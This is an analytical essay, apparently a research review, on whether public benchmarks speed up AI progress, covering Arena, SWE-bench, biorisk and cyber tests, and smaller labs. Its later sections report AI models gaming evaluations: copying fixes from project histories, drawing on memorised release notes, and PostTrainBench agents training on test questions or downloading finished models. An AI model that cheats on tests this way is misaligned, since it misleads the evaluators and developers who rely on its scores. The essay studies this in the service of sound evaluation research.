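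A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for identical models. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score is about 6 points. The highest of 50 such scores will on average be about 2.2 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. But developers usually test versions that differ. Suppose voters like some versions more than others, so that the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the developer tests 27 of them. The winner will then score about 42 points above the average version. Further votes will remove only the 4 or so points that came from luck, leaving a lead of about 38.

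Arena argues that a lasting gain of this kind must come from "substantial model improvements", and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. That is true if voters prefer the more capable model, but Willison notes that they also tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a certain length. OpenAI's experience with flattery showed how far users' approval can diverge from quality. Whatever voters prefer, a developer that picks among versions it has already trained creates no new ability. The leaderboard affects which version the public gets, and perhaps what the developer aims for in the next set.

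Arena has since tightened its rules, but its April 2026 policy, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets a developer test several unreleased versions at once, get the results privately and withdraw a version before the test is finished. A pre-release score now counts as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. A developer that puts a model on the leaderboard before its release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and Arena removes the model if that turns out to be false. These rules address what Meta did with Maverick. Singh and colleagues had also asked for a published limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time, and for permanent publication of every score, but Arena has adopted neither.

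In October 2026, Arena added a ranking for alignment. IT之家 reports that it measures whether models do things nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. If labs compete for first place, publicity may push them to make models more reliable, a goal few people who worry about acceleration would oppose.

### Higher scores without better models

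The Llama 4 episode suggests that publicity could mislead the public more than it speeds up AI. Labs may well care about public scores, but they can often raise a score without making the model more capable, by reporting only the favourable results, testing the model under special conditions or training it on tasks very much like the ones in the test.

Special conditions are common in tests of agents because the result depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the software that determines which tools the agent has, how long it can work and what happens when something fails. Marie cites researchers who improved GPT-4 Turbo's result by 10.7 percentage points by changing only the harness. In the first week of September 2026, four companies announced scores on the coding benchmark DeepSWE that ranged from 67.4% for Fable 5.1 to 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. That 8-point range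 is smaller than the gain from changing the harness, although the researchers measured the gain on a different test.

Companies also disagree about the same model on what is nominally the same benchmark:

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's figure | Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% |

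Marie attributes such gaps to differences in the harness, tools, budget, scoring or benchmark version. Meta reports much higher AutomationBench scores for its rivals than Anthropic does, so bias against competitors cannot be the whole explanation. But when test conditions alone can change a score by more than 20 points, a lab under pressure to announce a high number can get one more easily by changing the conditions than by training a better model.

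To test the effect of training on similar tasks, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Chatbot Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge, and gave each copy the MMLU exam questions.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
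|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific. Arena objected that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge is not representative of its leaderboard. The gains could also be more general than Singh and colleagues conclude, because MMLU tests factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and a model could become much better at answering people's requests without knowing any more facts. To check this, they would have needed to test the models on people's requests from somewhere other than Arena.

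People who take acceleration seriously reply that a lab has to improve its model to do well on a broad test, even if narrow tricks work on narrow ones. If an index averages ten benchmarks, ten extra points on one raise the average by only one point. A lab could prepare for each benchmark separately, and frontier labs can afford to buy the tasks. But a model trained on enough different kinds of work to do well on ten unlike tests has probably learned something useful, whatever the lab's motive.

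How far this answer holds depends on how broad the tests are. Baack and colleagues found that the most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning lean heavily towards science and mathematics. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, so a model that improved by 20 percentage points on the mathematics questions would gain about eight points overall, even if it improved in no other subject. The model would have gained a real ability, but the lab would have steered it towards mathematics rather than made general progress. Arena's prompts are more varied, but every vote depends on whether a person liked the answer, so one trick of style can win votes across all subjects.

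Labs want good public scores enough to spend six-figure sums and, in Meta's case, to prepare a special model. But their documented responses are mostly choices about what to test, release and announce. The argument also needs labs to develop abilities earlier because other people will see their scores. None of the documented responses shows a frontier lab doing this, although such a decision would be much harder to observe from outside.

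An outside tester can help separate real gains from empty ones with two checks. The first is to run the model that customers get, with the same harness and budget for every company, which removes the effect of special conditions. The second is to test the same ability on new tasks that no company has had a chance to prepare for, which exposes narrow training. If a gain survives both checks, the model has improved, but the lab might have improved it just as much for its customers without a public score.

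To isolate the effect of publicity, a benchmark maker would have to give labs the same information but vary whether the public sees the scores. It could test models on 20 abilities and send the labs all their results, but publish the scores for only 10 abilities, chosen at random. A year later, it could test the labs' models again on both the original tasks and new ones. If publicity speeds up development, the models will have improved more at the 10 published abilities, even on the new tasks. If it only inflates scores, that extra improvement will appear only on the original tasks.

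## What scores on targeted and untargeted tests show

Nobody has run an experiment to see which abilities labs would pursue without public benchmarks, but researchers have compared models' scores on different kinds of benchmarks. If public benchmarks strongly influence what labs work on, models should do especially well on the ones labs target and improve more slowly on tests that labs had no reason, or no chance, to target.

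### Benchmarks that labs report

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares benchmarks whose scores labs report with benchmarks whose scores they leave out. Google DeepMind, one of the labs whose behaviour the study examines, funded it and employs two of its five authors. The other three work at Epoch AI. The team published its code and its list of the benchmarks it counted as reported.

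Few models have taken all the same tests, so the researchers first needed a common scale. They assumed that a single number describes how capable a model is, and that its score on a benchmark is

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function *σ* turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If *α* is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 12%.

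The researchers fitted the values of *C*, *D* and *α* to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model that has taken only hard tests can then be compared with one that has taken only easy tests, as long as other models' scores link the two sets of tests. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers gave one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and measured everything else against it. On this scale, GPT-4.5 is at 2.09 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so GPT-5 was roughly a year's progress ahead of GPT-4.5.

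Ho and colleagues call a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, ever reported its own model's score on it. Unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so the researchers used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. They estimated each model's capability once from nine reported benchmarks and once from ten unreported ones. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average.

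At 0.55 units a year, 0.12 units is about a fifth of a year, or between two and three months. The paper gives a sixth of a year. It may have used the faster rate it estimates from April 2024, 0.69 units a year, at which 0.12 units does take about a sixth of a year.

To test whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks into random groups and counted how often the gap was at least as large. That share, the p-value, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on which benchmark set the scale. Researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they rule out chance. The study offers no firm evidence that labs tune their models for the benchmarks they report, or report only those on which their models do well. But with 19 benchmarks, it could easily have missed a real effect of two or three months.

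Reporting a score is also an imperfect sign of effort. A lab may report a benchmark it ran only once, or train for another for months without reporting it. If a fifth of the benchmarks in each group belonged in the other, the measured gap would be only 60% of the true one, which would be 0.20 units, or more than four months of progress.

The formula can also hide tuning. Suppose every lab trains for a reported benchmark, and every model gains the same amount, *t*, on it. The scores then depend on *C* + *t* − *D*, which equals *C* − (*D* − *t*), so an easier benchmark with no tuning would fit them equally well. The comparison can detect tuning only if some models have had more of it than others.

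A more serious problem for the debate about acceleration is that the study tests for narrow tuning, so it would miss a public target that raised ability everywhere. If a hard mathematics benchmark led labs to train their models to reason more carefully, and this raised a model's capability from 2.0 to 2.3 on every kind of task, the reported and unreported benchmarks would both give an estimate of 2.3. The gap between them would be zero, even though the mathematics benchmark had brought progress forward by more than six months.

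The unreported benchmarks were public too. They include SimpleBench (a set of trick questions) and a test based on the video game Factorio, and anyone could look up how models did on them. So the study compares public benchmarks that labs advertise with public benchmarks that they don't, and it cannot show what would happen if a benchmark did not exist.

Its results on individual labs are more useful for understanding steering. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic puts more effort into code and Google into images. Both companies could see the same public benchmarks, so something else must have led them to choose differently. Their customers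 are an obvious candidate, which fits the argument's second premise. Each company may still have used public benchmarks to pursue the abilities it had chosen.

### Public and private tasks

If labs need access to a benchmark's tasks to make progress on it, hiding the tasks should slow them down. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for such a difference in 60 text-based benchmarks. They measured saturation by comparing the score of the best model, *s*₁, with that of the fifth best, *s*₅:

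*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / (standard error of the difference)

*S* is near 1 when the leaders' scores are so close that random error could explain the gap, and near 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high if *S* is at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met that standard. The 56 public benchmarks and the four private ones had similar levels of saturation.

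Four benchmarks are too few to establish much. If about half of all benchmarks are saturated, the shares in a group of 56 and a group of four could differ by up to about 50 percentage points by chance, so only a very large effect of secrecy would be detectable. In addition, "private" here means only that the tasks are secret, so a lab that wants a high public score has the same reason to pursue the ability.

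Saturation is also a poor measure of speed. It depends on how close the leading models' scores are at one moment, while the worry about acceleration is about how soon the models reached those scores. If secrecy had delayed every lab by a year, the leading scores could still be just as close, and the saturation index would be just as high.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues adjusted for test size. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, so they used the square root of the number of questions to keep the largest tests from dominating. On a 400-question test where the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 86%, *S* is about 0.86 (high) with the square root and about 0.05 (low) with the full number. When they used the full number, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five bands. The order of the benchmarks barely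 changed, so comparisons between groups are more reliable than the count.

One of those comparisons tested whether the benchmarks that labs advertise most saturate sooner, as they should if labs work hardest on them. The number of developers' technical reports that mentioned a benchmark had almost no relation to its saturation, with a correlation of 0.05. This supports the argument's third premise only weakly, because the researchers took most of their benchmarks from those same reports, choosing only ones that appeared in at least five. The comparison is therefore mostly between popular benchmarks and very popular ones.

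The best predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and its number of questions. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Akhtar and colleagues think that labs gradually optimise their models for a fixed target, but acknowledge that their data do not identify the cause. Several generations of larger and better-trained models have also been tested on an old benchmark, so it would probably saturate even if no developer had ever looked at it.

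### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Pro

Researchers based mainly at Princeton University released the programming benchmark SWE-bench in 2023. When OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could program on their own, it repaired SWE-bench instead of building a new benchmark. The measurement was part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous abilities.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company repaired the benchmark. It had 93 programmers check 1,699 tasks, with three people reviewing each one. They rejected 68.3% of the tasks, mostly because the request was too vague or the hidden tests would fail correct solutions. OpenAI worked with the original researchers to publish 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. The same GPT-4o model scored 16% on the old version and 33.2% on the new one.

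OpenAI would probably have built a test like SWE-bench eventually. It had published a simpler coding benchmark of its own, HumanEval, in 2021, and a company that can organise about 5,000 expert reviews could also pay programmers to write new tasks. But in 2024 it adopted the academics' design, which suggests that outsiders had saved it some time.

By February 2026 OpenAI had concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress, because of the faulty tasks and contamination described earlier. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the request did not mention, and the model's reasoning included information about that setting from the software's release notes. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six points the best score had gained in the previous six months. Memorization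 alone could therefore have produced a gain of that size.

SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement and later rejected, had similar faults. In OpenAI's audit, an automated check followed by a researcher's review found that 27.4% of the public tasks were broken, while human programmers put the figure at 34.1%.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimated, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks are easier to pass because their hidden tests accept incomplete fixes. The model may have passed others by cheating. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects'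 change histories.

Even without these faults, the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months would not show that the benchmark caused any of it. Labs had paying customers for coding agents throughout, and their models might have improved as much if nobody had published SWE-bench Pro. Training on similar tasks, better harnesses and copied answers could also each have raised the score, and OpenAI's audit does not measure how much each contributed.

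OpenAI's requests to outsiders are harder to reconcile with the claim that public benchmarks make no difference to labs, because a lab that already had all the tests it needed would have little reason to ask for more. In February 2026 the company said it was building new coding evaluations and asked industry and academia to invest in original, privately written benchmarks too. After the second audit, it said it hoped the wider evaluation community would develop new tests written by experienced programmers.

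One explanation is that OpenAI's private coding tests have gaps, which would count against the first premise. Another is that it wanted tests that outsiders would trust. The company says it uses evaluation results for decisions about safety and release, and a safety claim is more convincing when someone else wrote the test. It may also have wanted a fair way to compare its models with competitors'. These last two reasons concern communication more than training. They don't imply that OpenAI's models would have improved more slowly without new public tests. But OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can distort research priorities, so it evidently lets some benchmark results influence what it works on.

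After OpenAI withdrew its support for one public coding benchmark, developers still had others to use, and by September 2026 four companies were announcing scores on DeepSWE. The episode shows how quickly a discredited benchmark can be replaced, but because developers still had a public target, it doesn't show how they would act without one.

### Training for the test

Older evidence suggests that public benchmarks influenced how developers trained their models. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) examines what happens when developers prepare a model for the kind of task in a test, without using the test's own questions. Developers do this deliberately when they add exam-style questions to the training data, and indirectly when they try several data mixtures and keep the one with the best benchmark scores. According to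 the paper, Google chose the data for its Gemma models this second way, and Meta did the same for Llama 3.

The researchers tested 56 models with published weights, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks that nearly every developer reported at the time: MMLU, the set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. To compare old and new models fairly, they fitted the equation

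*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

*A* is the score, and *r* is what a model would get by guessing. *C* is now the computing power used in pretraining, and *c* is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' advantage when computing power is equal. That advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

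Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K, none of them from the benchmarks' test questions. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, which eliminated the newer models' advantage. When the researchers trained only some of the older models on these examples, those models outperformed the other older models by about as much as the newer ones had.

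The newer models' lead depended on the format of the questions. Two other benchmarks were usually scored by checking which of several endings the model gave the highest probability, and on these the newer models had no clear lead. They gained a large lead when the researchers rewrote the questions so that the model had to pick a lettered answer, as in MMLU. Removing the letters from MMLU eliminated their lead there. The newer models were better at multiple-choice exams but had not necessarily learned more facts.

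This is some of the best evidence that public benchmarks have steered training, and it conflicts with the simple view that developers rely on private tests. But a small amount of further training was enough for the older models to catch up. After this adjustment, the progress since November 2023, measured as better scores for the same computing power, was only about a sixth as large as it had appeared. Without MMLU, the newer models would probably have had lower scores on multiple-choice exams but much the same knowledge.

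GSM8K is a less clear case. Solving word problems is a useful skill, and most users cannot retrain a model that lacks it, so a model that already has it is better for them, even if a competitor could easily have added it. The study is also about base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages, and it predates the reinforcement learning that now takes up much of labs' effort.

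More recent work shows that preparing for tests is still useful and still hard to detect from scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to choose pretraining data using a benchmark. The method represents benchmark questions and web pages as lists of numbers, with texts on similar subjects close together. It scores a sample of pages higher the closer they are to a benchmark question, then trains a classifier to score the rest of the collection in the same way. Even the top pages resemble the questions only moderately, so the method does more than collect copies of the test. A public benchmark can therefore influence a model's training data from the start. However, a lab could use private tasks in the same way, so the method does not require a public benchmark.

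*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gave models a short period of reinforcement learning on the test task before measuring them, without any extra training data. Before this preparation, the models ranked quite differently on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA. After all the models had the same preparation, the rankings agreed much better. Some of the original disagreement apparently came from how familiar each model was with each kind of question. Testing whether a public benchmark improved an ability would require removing the effect of this familiarity first.

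### Tests that labs had little reason or chance to pursue

Labs have no commercial reason to make a model better at helping with biological weapons. They may prefer low scores on tests of that ability, since they may have to add safeguards if a model scores high. If models still improve on these tests, something other than competition for high scores must be causing the improvement.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological-risk evaluations of eight labs for Epoch AI. Benchmarks, meaning sets of closed-ended questions with automatic grading, made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three that labs used most often all have public descriptions:

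| Benchmark | What it measures | State in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of WMDP | Textbook-style knowledge related to dangerous weapons | Largely saturated |
| Parts of LAB-Bench | Usefulness as an assistant in biology research | Largely saturated |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving practical problems in virology laboratories | Not saturated |

Models scored below human experts on most public biology benchmarks in early 2023, but two years later they clearly outscored experts on most of them. By then they had also outscored experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, where specialists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields.

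WMDP is the clearest case of progress without a motive to score well. Ho and Berg suggest that its makers designed it to help developers remove dangerous knowledge from models, so a developer that used it as intended would be trying to lower its model's score. LAB-Bench is a less clear case, because a lab that sells its models to biologists has a commercial reason to make them good research assistants. Some of the other benchmarks Ho and Berg tracked are the biology questions from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and labs have publicized their scores on both.

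These results support the view that labs would develop many abilities without a benchmark to aim at, since a model trained on a lot of biology can also answer questions about the dangerous parts. But preparing models for other public benchmarks could have contributed to their WMDP scores. WMDP is a multiple-choice test, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that developers had made their models much better at such tests by preparing them for MMLU and similar exams.

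Labs have commercial reasons to improve their models' knowledge of computer security, but they have had little chance to practise on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks. The institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reports whether a model can break into each network without help. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into a small, weakly defended one. In December the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded on its hardest network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The tests had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended.

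Labs could not train on these networks, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the rapid progress. Programming skill that labs developed for their customers probably helped a lot. But public security benchmarks also exist, and Ho and colleagues list one of them, Cybench, among those that labs have reported. Labs could therefore still have trained for the ability that the networks measure.

### The comparison nobody has made

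To measure the effect of a public benchmark, researchers would need to compare abilities that have one with similar abilities that do not. They cannot do this with existing data, because an ability that nobody tests has no scores. For example, continual learning lacks a good test, so it is hard to tell how fast AI systems are improving at it.

A government institute could create the missing comparison with a stricter version of the publicity experiment. It would again test models on 20 abilities and publish the tests for ten of them, chosen at random. It would keep the other ten tests and their results secret, even from the labs. Any difference in progress between the two groups a year later, measured with fresh tasks, would include the effect of information as well as publicity. The institute would have to test the models on its own computers to keep the secret questions from the labs.

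Twenty abilities might be too few to detect a difference between the groups. Suppose yearly progress varies between abilities with a standard deviation of 0.3 units on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, an invented but plausible figure. With ten abilities in each group, the difference between the groups would have to reach about 0.26 units, or nearly six months of progress, to be distinguishable from chance. To detect a difference of two months, the institute would need about 80 abilities in each group.

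Comparing published with unpublished abilities would also miss any benefit that spread from the first group to the second, which could be large. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined 96 versions of frontier models scored on the same 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Four of the benchmarks measure paid professional work or tool use, yet they correlated almost as strongly with the academic tests as with one another. One underlying factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks had in common. If training for one benchmark improves models in general, scores on all of them will rise, and the published and unpublished groups will look alike.

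Scores could also rise together for reasons unrelated to benchmarks. Newer models are built with more computing power, better data and better training methods, which help with almost every task. Zhu found that a model's release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. After he removed the part of each score that followed the date, the factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to just under 60%. He points out that this adjustment also removes real progress, since methods improve over time. If a benchmark had steadily improved all models, the adjustment would remove that effect too.

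In tests of agents, the harness is another shared cause. Developers tend to release new models and harnesses at about the same time, so a higher score could come from either. *CurveShift* (2026) finds that success on METR's hardest tasks rose by 9 percentage points a year, but cannot separate the two causes there. Newer models also did better on hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that uses no harness, so at least part of the improvement came from the models. These results don't show whether any public benchmark encouraged that improvement.

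Faster progress after a benchmark comes out also doesn't show that the benchmark caused it. Ho and colleagues built a method for detecting changes in the speed of AI progress and found that it nearly doubled around April 2024. They connect the change to reasoning models, which spread later that year. But dozens of benchmarks came out in the same period, and any of them would seem to have come just before an acceleration. The method also produced false alarms in 38% of simulations where progress never sped up.

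Computing power is the hardest shared cause to deal with. Ho and colleagues estimate that quadrupling the computing power used to train a model adds about 0.23 units of capability, and that better methods and data add about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) when computing power stays the same. If a benchmark helps researchers find better training methods, its effect is included in the second figure. That estimate's range is more than three times as wide as the 0.12-unit gap between reported and unreported benchmarks, so an effect the size of that gap could easily go unnoticed.

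Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared only models trained with equal computing power. That is a good way to look for better training methods, but it hides any effect that benchmarks have through investment. If a high public score persuades investors to pay for more chips, the extra computing power is an effect of the benchmark, and the comparison removes it. Without an adjustment for computing power, however, a researcher would attribute to the benchmark gains from chips that the lab would have bought anyway. The correct adjustment depends on how much of the spending the benchmark caused, which nobody has measured.

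## Smaller labs, open-weight developers and academic groups

Frontier labs can afford private tests and have many paying customers. Small companies, developers who publish their models' weights and university groups often lack the money for private tests, a large customer base, or both. A public benchmark could therefore change their work even if it changed nothing directly at OpenAI or Anthropic. This possibility challenges the argument's fourth premise, that a new benchmark has little effect through other developers.

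### What a test costs a smaller lab

A test costs about the same no matter who builds it. At the prices Barber and Denain report, a suite of 500 tasks costs up to $1 million, which would be negligible for OpenAI but a fifth of the budget of a startup that spends $5 million a year. The startup can avoid this expense by using a public benchmark. It also learns far more from the result than a frontier lab would, because it has no private suite.

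Some tests cost much more. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, said it would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, even 30 tasks would cost $1.5 million to $3 million. One frontier company told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet. A company with a weaker model doesn't have that option. Nobody could responsibly publish a test made of unfixed flaws, so small developers are unlikely to get one as a public benchmark.

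Other tests are cheap to make. In July 2026 the networking company Cisco released Antares, a family of small models that search a program's source code for the files responsible for a security flaw. Cisco said that existing coding benchmarks mostly measure whether an agent can find the code relevant to a particular bug report or development task. Antares gets only a general description of a type of flaw, so Cisco made its own test.

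Cisco did this without paying experts to write tasks (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026, *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*). GitHub, a site where programmers share code, publishes advisories about security flaws, and many of them link to the change that fixed the flaw. Cisco's researchers took the code from just before each fix and treated the source files that the fix changed as the correct answer. Software could therefore produce the answers to all 500 tasks.

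The score for each task combines precision (here, the share of the files the model names that are correct) with recall, the share of the correct files that it names:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a fix changed three files and the model names two, one of them correct, its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.4. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with an average F1 of only 0.229. In 38.4% of the tasks, no model found a correct file. One weakness is that models may have seen many of the fixes in training, since only 21 of the advisories date from 2026, but the low scores suggest that this has not helped them much.

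Cisco's largest model, Antares-3B, scored 0.223. Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) report in *Antares* that the IBM models they started from scored almost zero, and that they trained on a single machine with eight GPUs. According to Cisco's figures in Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026), running the test took about 15 minutes and cost less than $1 for Antares, compared with roughly five hours and more than $100 for GPT-5.5.

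Cisco developed the ability without a suitable public benchmark, though the lack of one may have slowed it down. It had its own reason to want the ability, since it sells security products and plans to build Antares-3B into them. Cisco is a large company and so an imperfect example of a small lab, but a much smaller company could have afforded one machine and a set of public advisories.

A public benchmark from somebody else would still have given Cisco more credibility. Cisco's model comes close to GPT-5.5 on a test that Cisco designed, so the company has to persuade buyers that the test is fair. Cisco has described the benchmark and published results for 27 models, which makes its fairness easier to judge and gives other security companies a target.

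SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, also built tests because public ones did not cover its needs. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), the company combined well-known public benchmarks with in-house ones for Korean usage, and chose several of the tests with contamination in mind. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an in-house suite for the next model, with 1,800 questions about abilities that people often use in the company's services. Developers study which tasks the model fails, improve it and test it again. The report credits this cycle with the new model's gains over the old one. Those gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the developers measured them on the same suite that guided the improvements.

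Both companies chose a narrow field where they had customers or expertise. A small lab can rarely beat the frontier labs at everything, so without a public benchmark it would probably concentrate on what its own customers need. A new benchmark is most likely to change a small lab's plans if it covers the lab's field and would be expensive to copy.

### Users that open-weight developers cannot see

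When people download a model and run it on their own computers, its developer gets no usage logs, ratings or revenue from them. For example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. Z.ai could not have learned from its logs which tasks the model failed.

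Open-weight developers can also earn much less than frontier labs. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, about as much as Anthropic took in every 28 hours in the first half of 2026. But the largest open-weight developers have plenty of user data. DeepSeek runs a chatbot and sells access to its models. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has a large cloud business and runs some of China's biggest shopping sites. A lack of user data is a more serious problem for developers that publish weights without running a popular service.

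The technical reports of Z.ai and DeepSeek describe both public and private tests. *GLM-5* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) include these:

| Report | Some of the public tests | Some of the in-house tests |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-bench Verified, and Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business | 85 server-side programming tasks; chains of related changes to one program; 1,220 translation samples |
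| DeepSeek-V4 | Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-bench Verified, and Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval | 30 coding tasks from DeepSeek's own work; 30 Chinese office tasks from 13 industries; comparisons of Chinese writing |

The GLM-5 paper highlights leading results on public benchmarks in its summary, but later states that "real-world experience matters more than leaderboards". Z.ai's in-house tests showed a wider gap between GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 than a public benchmark did. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5 scored 77.8% and Claude 80.9%, a difference of about three points. On Z.ai's chains of related changes, where an early mistake can spoil later steps, GLM-5 scored 52.3% and Claude 61.6%, a difference of about nine points. Z.ai said it was researching the causes of that gap, so a private result evidently influenced its plans.

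Z.ai also found ways to make tests and training tasks cheaply. To grade websites that models had built, it had an AI agent (Claude Code) click through each site and check whether it met the requirements. The agent agreed with human experts on 94% of 130 checks. Z.ai also used an automated system to turn real software problems into more than 10,000 coding environments for training. Buying that many at the usual price per task would have cost $2 million to $20 million, or up to a fifth of the company's 2025 revenue. An open-weight developer with Z.ai's skills can therefore measure and train coding ability in private.

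A private test can be too small to give precise scores. DeepSeek collected about 200 coding tasks from more than 50 of its engineers and kept 30 after checking their quality. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 67% of them and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 70%, a difference of one task. With 30 tasks, the standard error of each score is about 9 percentage points, compared with about 2 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek also surveyed 85 of its developers and researchers. Of these, 52% said the model was ready to be their main coding model and another 39% leaned towards yes. Such a survey is useful for judging whether a product is good enough, but it would not help much in choosing between two similar versions.

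A public score can also win users. Someone choosing among free models can easily compare their scores, so developers have good reason to report results on the same tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists the scores that developers report for their own models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at the command line, Moonshot reports 88.3% for Kimi K3, Z.ai reports 88.2% for GLM-5.3 and Alibaba reports 86.6% for Qwen3.8-Max.

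DeepSeek also promotes its models by comparing them with closed ones. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE and says the model surpasses Claude Opus 5, which scored 74.0%. Hardly any user would notice a 0.2-point difference, but it lets DeepSeek claim that a model anyone can download has beaten a leading closed one. The improvement over DeepSeek's previous Flash model, which scored 54.4%, is more important. The report does not establish how much of that gain came from pursuing public benchmarks, since DeepSeek's own engineers and paying customers also wanted a better coding model.

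### GLM-5.2 and PostTrainBench

A dispute about GLM-5.2 in July 2026 concerned a more worrying ability, improving other AI models. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether an AI agent can do post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a useful assistant. The agent gets a small model, a benchmark to improve it on, and ten hours with one GPU. It has to find or create data, choose a training method and train the model.

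When the benchmark came out in March, the best agent scored 23.2%, while the developers' own trained versions of the small models scored 51.1%. Agents sometimes beat the developers on individual tests. They also sometimes cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model instead of making one.

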